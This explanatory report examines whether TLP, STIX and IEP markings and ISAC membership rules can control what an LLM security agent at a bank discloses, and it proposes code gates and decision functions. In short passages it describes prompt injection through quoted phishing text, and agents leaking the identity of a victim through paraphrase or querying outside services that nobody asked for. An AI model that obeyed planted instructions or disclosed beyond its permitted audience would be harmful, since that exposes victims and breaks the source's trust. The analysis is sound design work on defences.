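# Can Machine-Readable Sharing Markings Govern What Language Model Agents Disclose?

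## What sharing markings are and how an agent meets them

A sharing marking is a label that shows who may receive a piece of information, or what a recipient may do with it. Computer security teams put these labels on the warnings they send one another about attacks. The most familiar are those of the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), which range from red, for information the recipient may not pass on, to clear, for information anyone may have. The people who created these conventions expected other people to follow them. A colleague who sees "amber" at the top of an email understands roughly what it means and could damage their reputation by ignoring it.

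Language model agents now read emails and files that carry sharing markings. An agent is a language model that reads data and uses software tools to take actions, such as sending messages. Whether a colour marking can control what an agent passes on depends partly on how the model behaves and partly on how much of the control is handled by ordinary software around it.

### Why organisations share, and why they hesitate

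*Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines threat information as anything that might help an organisation protect itself or detect an attacker. The smallest useful piece is an indicator, a technical trace of an attack such as the address of a server that controls malicious software, a suspicious domain name or the subject line of a phishing email. Larger pieces include descriptions of an attacker's habits, alerts about software flaws, prose reports and recommended settings for defensive tools.

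Attackers reuse their methods, but each victim sees only the attack on its own network. Sharing allows "one organization's detection to become another's prevention", a phrase that Johnson and colleagues credit to Tony Sager of the Center for Internet Security. In one of their invented scenarios, a foreign government sends malicious attachments to companies in a single industry. One company posts a sample of the malware to the industry's forum, a second company with a better laboratory works out which servers control it, and every member can then defend against similar attacks. In another scenario, a retailer does not release details of how thieves broke in, and attackers use the same method to breach several competitors in the following weeks.

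Records of an attack also contain information about its victim. Security logs can reveal what an organisation's defences can detect, and an attacker who learns this may change method or target. A leak can also disrupt a police investigation. In *A SoK for SoCs*, Vasan, Benkraouda and colleagues (2026) surveyed a small sample of 18 practitioners at five organisations who routinely produce and share threat intelligence. Seventeen named the exposure of private organisational or personal information as a difficulty, more than named any other. The paper also cites an industry-wide measurement in which 67% of security vendors analysed threats but only 17% shared intelligence. The gap may be due to commercial interests as well as caution.

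Analysts can remove sensitive details before they share a report, but this takes judgement because a victim's hostname and an attacker's look alike, and only the attacker's belongs in the report. If the analyst removes too much, the recipients have nothing to act on. With a marking, the source can leave the sensitive details in and limit the audience instead.

### What a marking asks of a recipient

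In the *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, the standard that the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) maintains, information moves to one or more recipients from a source, the person or organisation that first shares it and chooses its label. According to the *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, incident responders had used the protocol for nearly two decades, although FIRST published a formal version only in 2016 and the current one in August 2022.

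The source must make sure that recipients understand the label and can follow it. Recipients must stay within the label and any further limits the source adds, and must get the source's explicit permission before sharing more widely. There are four labels, one with a stricter variant. The examples below come from New Zealand's official guidance, NCSC's *Traffic Light Protocol*.

| Label | Who may have the information | Example from NCSC New Zealand |
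|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it | Details of an undisclosed breach, given to specific security staff in a meeting |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's own organisation who need to know | A report for the one organisation that a new flaw is likely to affect |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and the organisation's clients who need to know | A report on malware aimed at one sector, for institutions in that sector |
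| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | An advisory for a list of organisations that a recent flaw may affect |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | Public advice on working securely away from the office |

Some markings restrict how information may be used as well as who may see it. Johnson and colleagues describe a label, "currently under investigation", that forbids recipients to look up a suspect domain or download a malware sample, since either could alert the attacker. They also recommend a way to relax a marking once the reason for it has passed.

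The protocol relies on trust, because a colour cannot physically stop a recipient from forwarding an email. Members build that trust by meeting and talking. In many cases the protocol also relies on their membership of a body with its own rules, usually an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). ISACs collect and analyse threat information, send it to their members, and let organisations in one sector exchange warnings. The National Council of ISACs, which coordinates them in the United States, has 28 member organisations.

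ISACs and similar closed groups typically send material as STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a format from the standards body OASIS that lets one organisation's software read another's threat data. A STIX file, or bundle, contains separate objects for items such as an indicator, a piece of malware or a recommended response. A marking can cover a whole object or a single field inside it. OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1 Errata 01* (2025) gives the example of an indicator whose name is marked GREEN, its description AMBER and its detection pattern RED. Human analysts have an older equivalent, the "tear line" report, which separates material by sensitivity so that a recipient can detach the part that may be shared more widely.

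### A bulletin inside a bank's agent

For example, a bank might belong to a financial-sector ISAC whose analysts uncover a phishing campaign against a credit union and send members a bulletin as a STIX bundle. The ISAC is the source because its analysts chose the markings.

| Part of the bulletin | Content | Marking |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious domain | A web domain that imitates a payroll company's login page | TLP:AMBER |
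| Description | An account of the attack that names the credit union | TLP:AMBER+STRICT |
| Advice | Steps for spotting and blocking this kind of phishing | TLP:GREEN |

STIX 2.1's built-in colours do not include AMBER+STRICT, so the ISAC adds that label through the format's extension mechanism. Such a mixed bulletin is realistic, since OASIS's own example puts three colours on one object.

The bank's staff use an agent for security work. The agent runs on a hosted model, so the bank sends the text it wants processed to another company's servers. Arrangements like this are still uncommon in parts of the trade. Only 3 of the 18 practitioners whom Vasan and colleagues surveyed listed language models among their main ways of analysing logs to produce intelligence. Of the same 18, 14 thought AI could help find and remove private information, but 12 worried that AI systems without sufficient controls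 would breach privacy or regulatory rules.

Vendors have introduced agents for threat-intelligence work anyway. Microsoft's *Threat Intelligence Briefing Agent* writes briefings for security teams and executives. Karwat (2026), in *EclecticIQ MCP Server*, announced that agents could now create and link records in EclecticIQ's threat-intelligence platform. Previously, they could reason about the material but not record it.

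The bulletin passes through such an agent in four stages. Cooper Cyber Coffee, an open-source project that links Anthropic's Claude Desktop application to the threat-intelligence database OpenCTI, documents a typical version of this process.

1. **Retrieval.** An employee asks about new threats. The model picks a suitable search, and a connecting program runs it against the database and collects the matching records, among them the bulletin.
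2. **Context.** The program turns the records into text and adds them to the model's context, which is all the text the model has in front of it when it produces its next output. The context also holds the operator's instructions and the conversation so far.
3. **Tool call.** The model may write a further structured request, such as "look up this domain" or "send this email", which ordinary software then carries out.
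4. **Outgoing message.** The model's words reach a person, another system or a web page.

A marking can become ineffective at any of these stages. STIX ties a label to a field by reference, but the context is one continuous run of text, so the connecting program has to write each label beside the words it covers. If the program copies the description without its marking, the model has no label to follow. Because the bank's model is hosted, the second stage also sends the bulletin to another company before the agent has answered anyone. By default, Cooper Cyber Coffee guards against this transfer by sending only TLP:CLEAR records to the cloud model and holding back everything else, including unmarked records.

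At the third stage, when the agent looks up the malicious domain on an outside reputation service, it shares the domain with that service, though nobody asked it to. At the fourth, the agent can leave out the credit union's name and still write enough about its size and location for a reader to identify it. Disclosure therefore has to include revealing the substance of information as well as repeating its exact words.

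Two technical standards have made such connections much easier to build. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data sources. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, and its latest version dates from July 2026 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects agents to each other, including agents at different companies. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group, explains that an agent publishes a card describing what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents use the card to hand it tasks without a person in between. More than 150 organisations support A2A, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms*.

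These connections also expose agents to prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in text that a model will read, so that the model follows them as if its operator had given them. Threat reports can easily contain such instructions because they often quote phishing emails and other text that attackers wrote.

### Five requests

In the days after the bulletin arrives, the bank's agent receives five requests.

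1. **Brief the bank's own security team.** The head of security wants a summary for the morning meeting.
2. **Brief the outsourced security provider.** An outside firm watches the bank's network at night and asks what it should look for.
3. **Warn a client.** A business that banks there uses the same payroll company, and its account manager wants to alert it.
4. **Answer another company's agent.** An insurer's agent asks over A2A whether the bank knows of any current phishing against payroll logins.
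5. **Post to a public site.** The communications team wants a notice for the bank's fraud-warning page.

A useful reply to any of them could draw on all three parts of the bulletin. The agent has to work out who will receive the reply and what the relevant label permits for that recipient, then write a reply that stays within that limit. An experienced analyst at the bank might settle some of these cases in seconds and call the ISAC about others.

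### Three meanings of "govern"

A marking might govern the agent's replies in the weak sense that the model can read it and correctly say which part of the bulletin is AMBER+STRICT and what that means. This is worth checking because a model that misreads the label is unlikely to respect it. But a correct definition is poor evidence of what the same model will write an hour later, when an account manager is in a hurry and naming the credit union would make the warning more convincing.

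A stronger claim is that the model usually obeys the label. Researchers can test this by giving a model many requests and measuring how often its replies stay within the label. That rate has to be very high to be reassuring. An agent that sends 500 messages a day and respects its markings in 99% of them makes five improper disclosures daily. A rate measured on ordinary requests may also collapse under prompt injection, where an attacker searches for wording that makes the model disobey.

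The strongest meaning is that the system around the model makes a violation impossible, or at least detectable, whatever the model writes. A gate is ordinary program code that allows or blocks an action by a fixed rule. It could keep the credit union's name out of the model's context, or check a message's recipients against its label before the message leaves. Cooper Cyber Coffee's filter is a simple gate that acts before the model reads anything. The EclecticIQ product relies on other controls. Karwat describes an agent that asks for confirmation at every step, works within the user's existing permissions and writes to an audit log.

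Prevention protects the source better than detection does. If a gate blocks the email, the credit union's name stays inside the bank. If an audit log records the email, the ISAC may eventually learn who leaked the name and can decide whether to keep sending the bank its bulletins, but the insurer or the public already has the name. However, gates that apply fixed rules need definite inputs. A program can easily check whether a message contains a particular domain name, but it has much more difficulty deciding whether the outside firm in the second request belongs to the bank's "organisation", or whether a vague sentence about a mid-sized credit union identifies the victim.

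## What the marking standards say and what a machine can decide from them

A gate on the bank's outgoing messages needs a computable rule for whether to send or hold a given item for a given recipient. Software can easily recognise a Traffic Light Protocol label, but applying the label's definition takes a person's judgement. Two other standards partly address this problem. STIX specifies where the label goes in a file, and the less familiar Information Exchange Policy covers permitted uses as well as audiences.

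### The Traffic Light Protocol, label by label

Version 2.0 is still FIRST's current version. On 1 October 2026 FIRST announced optional use cases, with guidelines and examples for defenders and incident responders in different situations. Neither the announcement nor the standard mentions AI.

FIRST requires a label to contain no spaces and keep its original wording in every language, and only the labels on FIRST's list are valid. A program can therefore find a label by matching a few fixed strings. The remaining advice on presentation is for human readers. Authors should put the label in an email's subject line, print it in 12-point type or larger, and choose colours that people with poor sight can read.

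FIRST deliberately optimised the protocol for easy adoption, human readability and "person-to-person sharing". It is "not a formal classification scheme", and FIRST did not design it to handle licensing terms or encryption rules. Software may use the labels, but FIRST leaves the designers of each automated exchange to define how, and their choices must comply with the standard.

TLP:CLEAR gives those designers little trouble. It sets no limit on disclosure apart from ordinary copyright, so a gate can let the information through.

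TLP:RED limits information to its individual recipients, such as the people present at a meeting. Sources may use it when nobody could act on the information effectively without significant risk to the privacy, reputation or operations of the organisations involved. A program could check a message's addressees against a list of the permitted recipients, but the label does not contain that list. Suppose a bank employee receives a RED message and asks the bank's agent, which runs on another company's servers, to summarise it. The bank has then sent the message to that company, though no other person has read it. FIRST's definition does not cover this case.

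TLP:GREEN lets recipients share information within their community, but not through public channels. FIRST defines a community as a group with common goals, practices and informal trust relationships, which can be as broad as all the cybersecurity practitioners in a country. If the source has not defined the community, recipients should assume it is the cybersecurity and defence community. A gate can enforce the ban on public channels because the operator knows which tools publish to the web, but it cannot look up who belongs to a community because no database records who informally trusts whom.

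TLP:AMBER is harder still. Besides the need-to-know limit, FIRST restricts the purpose: recipients may share the information only to protect their organisation and its clients and prevent further harm. Both "organisation" and "client" have special meanings here:

- An organisation is a group whose members share a formal affiliation and follow common policies. FIRST adds that it can be as broad as all the members of an information-sharing body. The "organisation" that receives the ISAC's bulletin might therefore be the bank or the whole ISAC, and ISACs differ on this in their own rules.
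- Clients are people or entities that receive cybersecurity services from the organisation. The business in the third request receives banking services, so it may not be a client in this sense, even though the bank calls it one. The outsourced security provider fits the definition even less well, because it sells the service and the bank is *its* client.

A program that looked up "client" in the bank's customer database would therefore apply the wrong test. FIRST's definitions do not make such a mistake illegal. The White House's *Federal Government Use of TLP* (2024) describes the protocol as "not legally binding" and as a way to communicate expectations about where data may go.

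### How STIX carries a marking

STIX stores each marking as a separate object, called a marking definition, with a unique identifier. Other objects can refer to it through two properties. The `object_marking_refs` property applies a marking to an entire object, while `granular_markings` applies one to particular fields, which the producer names in a list of selectors.

The fragment below shows how the credit union bulletin could look. It follows the layout in *Data Markings*, part of the documentation for stix2, a Python library that writes STIX files. It omits several required properties and uses short names instead of the long identifiers in a real file.

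```json
[
  {
    "type": "indicator",
    "id": "indicator--payroll-phish",
    "pattern": "[domain-name:value = 'payroll-login.example']",
    "description": "Staff at (name of credit union) received ...",
    "object_marking_refs": ["marking-definition--AMBER"],
    "granular_markings": [
      {
        "selectors": ["description"],
        "marking_ref": "marking-definition--AMBER-STRICT"
      }
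    ]
  },
  {
    "type": "course-of-action",
    "id": "course-of-action--advice",
    "description": "Check the address of any payroll login page ...",
    "object_marking_refs": ["marking-definition--GREEN"]
  }
]
```

A program can read all of these markings without interpreting a word of English.

OASIS allows a selector to pick out a property or an item in a list. In its *Using Granular Markings*, an invented organisation called Gotham puts RED on an indicator's description and GREEN on a single item in the indicator's list of labels. But a selector cannot pick out part of a string, and a description is one string, so the ISAC cannot put AMBER+STRICT on the credit union's name and GREEN on the rest of the sentence. It has to mark the whole description at the level its most sensitive word requires, or divide the text between objects.

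A source that wants to add its own condition can attach a statement marking, which holds free text such as a copyright notice or terms of use. The invented company in OASIS's *Using Marking Definitions* applies both a statement and a TLP colour to the same indicator. OASIS notes that statements are generally not machine-readable, and it defines no behaviour for them. Ordinary code at the bank's gate could not reliably interpret a condition like "do not share with insurers".

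OASIS also forbids anyone to revise a marking definition. If a producer could change a definition from "Reuse Allowed" to "Reuse Prohibited", the terms would silently change on every object that refers to it. To change the terms, the producer has to create a new definition and update each object to refer to it. An agent that saved an earlier copy of an object will keep using the old terms unless its operator refreshes the copy.

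The ISAC needs an extension for AMBER+STRICT because STIX 2.1's built-in definitions cover only the colours in the first version of TLP (WHITE, GREEN, AMBER and RED), and OASIS bars producers from creating others of that type. After FIRST replaced WHITE with CLEAR and added AMBER+STRICT, CISA asked MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, to find a way to represent the new labels. MITRE created an extension and described it in OASIS's *Proposed STIX extension for TLP 2.0*. A GitHub user, chadillac, later complained that the Python library's built-in settings lacked both new labels, and a reply pointed to the extension.

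The extension may not protect the bulletin, because OASIS allows software that doesn't recognize an extension either to reject the content or to ignore the extension. A program that ignored the AMBER+STRICT extension would still read the AMBER marking on the indicator as a whole. It could release the credit union's name to the bank's clients and still comply with STIX. If the ISAC had put no marking on the whole object, the program would find no restriction on the description.

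OASIS lists both object-level and granular markings among STIX's optional features, so a product can support the format without supporting its markings. The 2025 corrections left the conformance requirements unchanged, according to the errata notice, OASIS's *STIX Version 2.1* (2025).

### When two labels cover the same text

The bulletin's description has two markings, AMBER from the object and AMBER+STRICT from the field. According to MITRE's documentation of the STIX 1.2 TLP markings, the most restrictive colour applied in such cases, so an item marked both GREEN and AMBER counted as AMBER.

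That rule was part of the TLP component, and the wider standard was less definite. OASIS's *STIX Version 1.2.1. Part 13* (2016) requires each marking system to resolve conflicts among its own labels, but leaves the result of a conflict between two systems undefined. STIX Project's *Marking Data*, a guide for developers, described the result as undefined even for an item marked both GREEN and RED, and left producers and consumers to agree on how to treat it. STIX 2.1 allows several markings on one object or field, but neither it nor TLP 2.0 has a rule for combining them.

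Vendors have had to choose a rule themselves. In *STIX 2.1 Data Markings*, EclecticIQ acknowledges the gap, and its threat-intelligence platform applies the old most-restrictive rule. That default is sensible for the bulletin because it would keep the description at AMBER+STRICT.

The rule causes trouble when a source wants to release part of a strictly marked document. If a RED report contains a GREEN paragraph of advice, the most restrictive colour also applies to the advice. In a 2016 discussion on an OASIS mailing list, Chris Ricard of FS-ISAC, the financial sector's ISAC, called handling a whole document at its highest marking the easiest solution, but noted that it failed to support "tear sheets", the detachable parts of a tear-line report. Smith (2016), of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, described how another community gave each document a cover marking with the highest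 restriction inside and a separate default marking that individual parts could override. With that arrangement, a program can tell whether the GREEN paragraph is an exception or a mistake, but STIX 2.1 does not make the distinction.

Agents often face this problem because they combine material from several fields. If the bank's agent writes one paragraph from the AMBER domain and the GREEN advice, the most-restrictive rule makes the paragraph AMBER. The agent can avoid the AMBER marking by answering from the advice alone.

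The rule also depends on each stricter colour reaching a smaller audience, which FIRST's definitions do not quite guarantee. A bakery that buys security monitoring from a recipient of threat information is a client but probably not part of the cybersecurity community, so the definitions, read literally, would let it receive AMBER information but not GREEN. An analyst would ignore this oddity. A program that ranks the colours would also release the GREEN material to the bakery, but one that works out each label's audience separately would block it. The designer has to choose between these readings.

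### What the Information Exchange Policy adds

FIRST created the Information Exchange Policy (IEP) to express more than colour markings can. In *Information Exchange Policy 2.0 Framework Definition*, MacDonald, McKitrick and Kaeo (2019) observe that a source needs to convey more than who may receive information. Each policy is a fixed record with a unique identifier. A source can embed the whole record in its data or link to a policy that many organisations share.

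| Field | Possible values | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt in transit | MUST or MAY | Whether the recipient has to encrypt the information when sending it on |
| Permitted actions | None; contact for instruction; internally visible; externally visible but indirect; externally visible and direct | What the recipient may do with the information |
| Affected party notifications | MAY or MUST NOT | Whether the recipient may warn the victims of a compromise or threat |
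| TLP | RED, AMBER, GREEN or WHITE | Who may receive the information |
| Provider attribution | MAY, MUST or MUST NOT | Whether the recipient names the organisation that provided it |
| Unmodified resale | MAY or MUST NOT | Whether the recipient may sell it as received or in an equivalent format |
| Start date and end date | A date, or empty | When the policy applies |
| External references | Web links | Where to find relevant contracts, licences or conditions |
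| Identifier, IEP version, name and description | Identifying details | Which policy this is; the description may not add conditions |

IEP's field for permitted actions is probably the most useful one for an agent. TLP covers who may receive the payroll domain but has no specific rule about opening the attacker's login page. IEP can allow searches of the bank's own logs but forbid anything visible to a third party. Its next level also allows indirect, passive actions, but none that the attacker would see. An operator could sort the agent's tools by level once, and at this second level a gate could then allow a query to a reputation service and block a visit to the phishing site.

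A gate can also check dates. A source can attach one policy that embargoes information until Friday and another that permits sharing afterwards. The notification field covers a common case in which the victim is outside the permitted audience. Under AMBER with notifications allowed, the bank could tell the credit union about the parts of the bulletin that concern it, even though the credit union is neither part of the bank nor one of its clients.

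Other fields still require judgement. A recipient that must not name the provider can delete the name, but MacDonald and colleagues warn that a reader may be able to infer it from the information itself. The resale ban covers "semantically equivalent" formats, such as the same data converted to another file type, but the recipient may sell information it derived from the original. An agent's summary could count as either an equivalent format or derived information.

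The framework also contains inconsistencies that a careful reader can work around but a programmer cannot. Its definition of AMBER allows sharing with "clients or customers" who need the information for their protection. A later table, which combines each colour with the notification rule, limits AMBER information to the recipient's own organisation and, where notification is allowed, the affected party. Software built from the definition would warn the bank's business customer, but software built from the table would not. For RED with notifications allowed, the table's heading limits the information to the original recipient and the affected party, but the explanation beneath it also allows the recipient's colleagues to see it.

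IEP resolves conflicts between policies with a restrictive default. If two policies apply to the same information at the same time, recipients must instead use a policy that sets the colour to RED, requires encryption, limits actions to the recipient's own network and forbids both attribution and notifying victims. Two overlapping GREEN policies would therefore produce RED. The same default applies when software cannot retrieve a policy that a source has linked to, so a broken link restricts sharing rather than exposing the information.

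MacDonald and colleagues state that an IEP is not a legal agreement, so it creates no legal duty by itself. They let the designers of each exchange protocol decide whether a violation has consequences.

STIX still does not include IEP. OASIS contributors accepted the first version of IEP for STIX 2.0, then removed it because it lacked implementation detail. OASIS's *STIX 2.1 Proposal Information Exchange Policy Marking Objects* (2017) suggested two new marking types to restore it. IEP 2.0 arrived in November 2019 with a detailed specification for software, yet the April 2025 text of STIX 2.1 still states that a future version will include IEP "once a machine-usable specification for it has been defined". A reviewer of STIX 2.0 had already asked OASIS to demote or delete that sentence as speculation, but the issue remained unresolved. Some groups may use IEP privately, because its policy files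 can travel separately from STIX, but an agent's operator cannot expect incoming STIX bulletins to carry it.

US government markings describe audiences more concretely. Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI) is unclassified material that law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect, and its markings can limit circulation to groups such as federal employees. The government's Access Control Specification goes further by pairing permitted or forbidden actions with attributes such as a person's nationality or organisation. STIX can carry both kinds of marking through extensions. A gate can evaluate these rules directly if it has trustworthy records of each recipient's attributes. The government is more likely to have such records for its own staff than a bank is to have them for an insurer's staff.

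### AMBER as a decision function

Suppose the bank's engineers try to turn TLP:AMBER into code. The function takes one item of information, one proposed recipient and the purpose of sharing:

```text
may_share(item, recipient, purpose):
    if the source has given explicit permission:
        return yes
    if an extra restriction from the source forbids it:
        return no
    if recipient is outside the organisation
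       and recipient is not a client:
        return no
    if recipient does not need this item for protection:
        return no
    if purpose is not to protect the organisation or its
       clients and prevent further harm:
        return no
    return yes
```

For AMBER+STRICT, the engineers delete the line about clients. The logic takes a few minutes to write. The difficulty is in finding the inputs.

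| Input | What the marking provides | What the bank must find elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Which rule applies | The label | Nothing |
| Extra restrictions | A free-text statement, if the source wrote one | An interpretation of the statement |
| Recipient's identity | Nothing | A verified account, address or agent credential |
| Affiliation | Nothing | Staff and contractor records, and a decision about what "organisation" means |
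| Client status | Nothing | A list of those who receive cybersecurity services from the bank |
| Need to know | Nothing about this recipient; FIRST's definition sets the general test | Rules based on job roles, or a person's judgement |
| Purpose | The permitted purposes, through FIRST's definition | The actual purpose of this request |
| Source's permission | Nothing; the STIX object may identify its creator | A recorded answer from the source |

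Almost every fact about the recipient comes from outside the marking. While the committee was still drafting STIX 2.1, a contributor to an OASIS mailing list argued that AMBER and RED depend on context that STIX's fixed TLP objects do not carry. The contributor suggested a field called `distribution_refs`, in which a source could refer to the identities of the intended recipients, and noted that it could also help trace leaks. With such a list, a machine could have looked up several of the unknowns above. The STIX 2.1 standard kept the fixed objects and did not add the field.

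Even identifying the recipients takes some care. An email address may belong to a mailing list whose membership changes weekly, so the function has to check every current member. In the fourth request, a credential may prove that the agent belongs to the insurer without showing which person will read the answer.

Need to know is a judgement about a particular person and a particular fact. The business customer may need the malicious domain in order to block it, but has no obvious need for the credit union's name. The function must therefore run separately on each field, even when two fields have the same colour. The bank could approximate need with a rule such as "security staff may see all phishing alerts". Code can apply that rule consistently, but it is the bank's policy, and the ISAC may never have agreed to it.

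Purpose is easier to misstate than job role. An account manager who wants to impress a customer, or an attacker who plants instructions in an email, can describe the request as protective. Checking the purpose is therefore useless if the gate accepts whatever is stated. A link to an open incident in the bank's case system would be better evidence, though a real incident does not prove that every message about it is necessary.

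With these inputs in place, the function handles the bank's five requests unevenly:

- **The bank's own security team** is straightforward. The staff directory shows that the head of security belongs to the bank, and the role makes the need plain. The briefing can use every part of the bulletin.
- **The outsourced security provider** depends on whether the bank and the ISAC count a contractor as part of the organisation. If they do, the provider may receive both the domain and the description, subject to need. If they do not, AMBER blocks the domain as well, even though the provider's job is to look for it.
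- **The business customer** may receive the domain only if the bank's service to it counts as cybersecurity. The description stays inside the bank in either case because AMBER+STRICT excludes clients.
- **The insurer's agent** gets neither the domain nor the description if "organisation" means the bank. If the insurer belongs to the same ISAC and the ISAC treats its whole membership as one organisation, both could be open to it, again subject to need.
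- **The public website** gets none of the three parts as they stand, since even GREEN rules out public channels. A gate needs only the labels and a list of tools that publish to the web. The bank can write general advice from its own knowledge, or ask the ISAC for permission.

A program can settle the first and last requests with records that most banks already have. The middle three depend on definitions that someone at the bank must set in advance, preferably after asking the ISAC. Until then, a safe function must be able to hold the message and ask a person, as well as answer yes or no. Treating a missing input as "yes" would leak information whenever a record was incomplete.

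Holding messages causes delays that the protocol's creators hoped to avoid. MacDonald and colleagues explain that TLP was originally meant to speed up action by declaring in advance where information could go, so that recipients would not have to keep asking the source. If the bank's agent refers every contractor and customer to an analyst, the delays return. Recording each decision would reduce them, because an analyst would not have to approve the same contractor again for every bulletin.

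The function also has to run before the agent writes anything, because when the bank sends the bulletin to its hosted model, the company that runs the model becomes a recipient. That company is the bank's supplier, not its client, so AMBER permits the transfer without the ISAC's permission only if the company counts as part of the bank's organisation.

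## Membership rules and law that give markings force

FIRST's definition of AMBER leaves open whether a supplier counts as part of the recipient's organisation. An ISAC can decide this for its own members, who accept its rules when they join. Three ISACs have decided it differently, so a gate that follows one ISAC's rules can break another's.

REN-ISAC (2023), which serves universities and research institutions, issued version 3.1 of its sharing policy in April 2023. The *Operating Rules* of FS-ISAC, which serves the financial sector, took effect in 2022. CI-ISAC (2026), an Australian body for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, issued version 6.0 of its rules in January 2026.

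### What AMBER permits under each set of rules

Suppose the outsourced security provider asks the bank for the malicious domain in the credit union bulletin, which marks the domain AMBER. Under REN-ISAC's rules, the bank could share it if the provider's contract requires confidentiality, because REN-ISAC counts such providers as part of the member's organisation. FS-ISAC's rules also allow sharing with a provider bound by such a contract, but only to reduce risks to the member.

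CI-ISAC forbids members to give AMBER information to a managed service provider "or any other agent or third party", where "agent" means a person or company that acts for the member. In version 6.0, CI-ISAC added an exception for providers that sign a mutual non-disclosure agreement with CI-ISAC itself. A confidentiality clause in a provider's contract with the member is not enough. Providers that are themselves CI-ISAC members do not need the agreement.

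FIRST's standard would let the bank share the domain with its business customer if the bank provides that customer with cybersecurity services. REN-ISAC has a similar rule for groups such as the members of a regional research network. FS-ISAC's definition of AMBER excludes clients, so an account manager could follow FIRST's standard and still break FS-ISAC's rules. CI-ISAC's ban on third parties appears to exclude the customer too.

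For the insurer's agent, the answer depends on whether members may share AMBER with one another. REN-ISAC makes its whole membership the default audience. FS-ISAC's rules are inconsistent. Its overview prohibits sharing AMBER "outside of the membership", which suggests that members may exchange it, but its definition of AMBER lists only the member's own staff and service providers. A cautiously designed gate would apply the narrower rule.

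The credit union's name carries the stricter label, AMBER+STRICT. REN-ISAC's rules for that label exclude clients and outside providers, except for provider employees who have gone through REN-ISAC's vetting. FS-ISAC's rules and its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations* still list only RED, AMBER, GREEN and WHITE, so neither covers how FS-ISAC members should handle AMBER+STRICT.

All three bodies treat unmarked information as AMBER, CI-ISAC through its *Traffic Light Protocol Designations* (2023). The table compares their other rules.

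| | REN-ISAC | FS-ISAC | CI-ISAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default label | AMBER, but RED on one mailing list | AMBER | AMBER |
| AMBER to outside service providers | Allowed if their contracts require confidentiality | Allowed on the same condition, to reduce risks to the member | Forbidden unless the provider signs an agreement with CI-ISAC or is a member |
| Automated feeds | GREEN may go to trusted third parties; AMBER may go to employees who need it and the member's own constituents, and further only with an extra marking | Each feed needs its own credentials; the general TLP rules cover handling | No separate handling rule |
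| Penalties | Reaffirming the policy, counselling, reprimand or loss of membership | None specific to TLP; binding arbitration of disputes | Possible loss of membership; an arbitrator may require a public statement of the breach |

Software for these feeds would break the rules of all three bodies if it treated a missing STIX marking as "no restriction". To follow REN-ISAC's rules, it must also record how each item arrived, because an unmarked message is RED on one mailing list and AMBER elsewhere. AMBER data from REN-ISAC's automated feed also appears to have a smaller audience than AMBER information in an email.

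Some of the rules directly affect how agents work. REN-ISAC forbids members from sharing AMBER information for general awareness or "enrichment", which means adding context from other sources to an indicator. An agent that sends the payroll domain to an outside reputation service is doing roughly the same thing. REN-ISAC also tells members to paraphrase its emails instead of forwarding them, since the headers can reveal the names of its mailing lists. CI-ISAC, by contrast, forbids members from summarising confidential information unless this is reasonably necessary for sharing threat information. A language model summarises almost everything it handles, so its operator would need to know which body sent the text.

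The US government's Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) programme, which CISA runs, gives markings a more direct effect. According to CISA's *Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) Frequently Asked Questions* (2021), the system sends a company's WHITE and GREEN submissions to all participants and its AMBER submissions only to federal agencies. A computer can apply this rule because CISA has already decided who belongs to each audience.

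### Whether a hosted model is a third party

FS-ISAC's and CI-ISAC's rules do not mention AI, and neither do REN-ISAC's definitions, examples or rules for automated data. Readers therefore have to infer whether a member that sends a bulletin to a hosted model has shared it with a third party.

The closest comparison is a REN-ISAC example in which a university loads REN-ISAC's threat data into a security vendor's cloud application. REN-ISAC allows this because the data stays isolated within the university's account. If the vendor did not separate its customers' data, or made the threat data available to all of them, the upload would be a sharing violation.

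In another example, a managed security provider can see network-protection rules that a college derived from REN-ISAC data. REN-ISAC reasons that the provider therefore "indirectly has access" to the data. It allows this access for AMBER data, but for AMBER+STRICT data only if it has vetted the provider's staff.

A hosted model resembles the acceptable cloud application if the company running it keeps each customer's text separate. Training on that text could undo the separation, because the model might later reproduce parts of the bulletin for another customer. If the company's employees can read stored conversations, for example to investigate misuse, the second example also applies, and the company needs a contractual duty of confidentiality.

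The analogy works reasonably well for the AMBER domain. It does not settle how to handle the AMBER+STRICT description, because the cloud example gives no colour for the data and REN-ISAC's rules otherwise exclude outside providers at that level. Without the source's permission, it is safer to keep the description out of the hosted model.

CI-ISAC's rules seem stricter. Read literally, they bar a member from sending AMBER text to a hosted model unless the model company has signed a non-disclosure agreement with CI-ISAC, because the company is a third party and the rules make no exception for isolated accounts. Many members could find it hard to get a large model company that has never dealt with CI-ISAC to sign one.

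CI-ISAC probably did not intend the literal reading. It expects members to store and process its information on their IT systems, and many organisations rent those systems from cloud companies. If all processing on another company's servers were sharing, a member would break the rules by receiving an AMBER advisory in a hosted mailbox. But the rules do not distinguish a hosted mailbox from a hosted model, so a member that wants to use a hosted model with AMBER material should ask first.

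FS-ISAC's exception for service providers could cover a hosted model that helps the bank's security team, as long as the contract protects confidentiality. It would not cover an employee who pastes the bulletin into a consumer chatbot whose terms contain no such promise. FS-ISAC also forbids users to share login credentials with one another. It is unclear under its rules whether an agent that logs in as an analyst counts as another user. Using a separate automated-feed account, which FS-ISAC provides for machines, would avoid the question.

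CISA's *Automated Indicator Sharing Terms of Use* (2022), the contract for the government's feed, also let a participant use others to help meet its responsibilities only if they have agreed in writing to comply with the terms. If that clause covers a model company, the company's standard commercial contract would not be enough unless it included such a promise.

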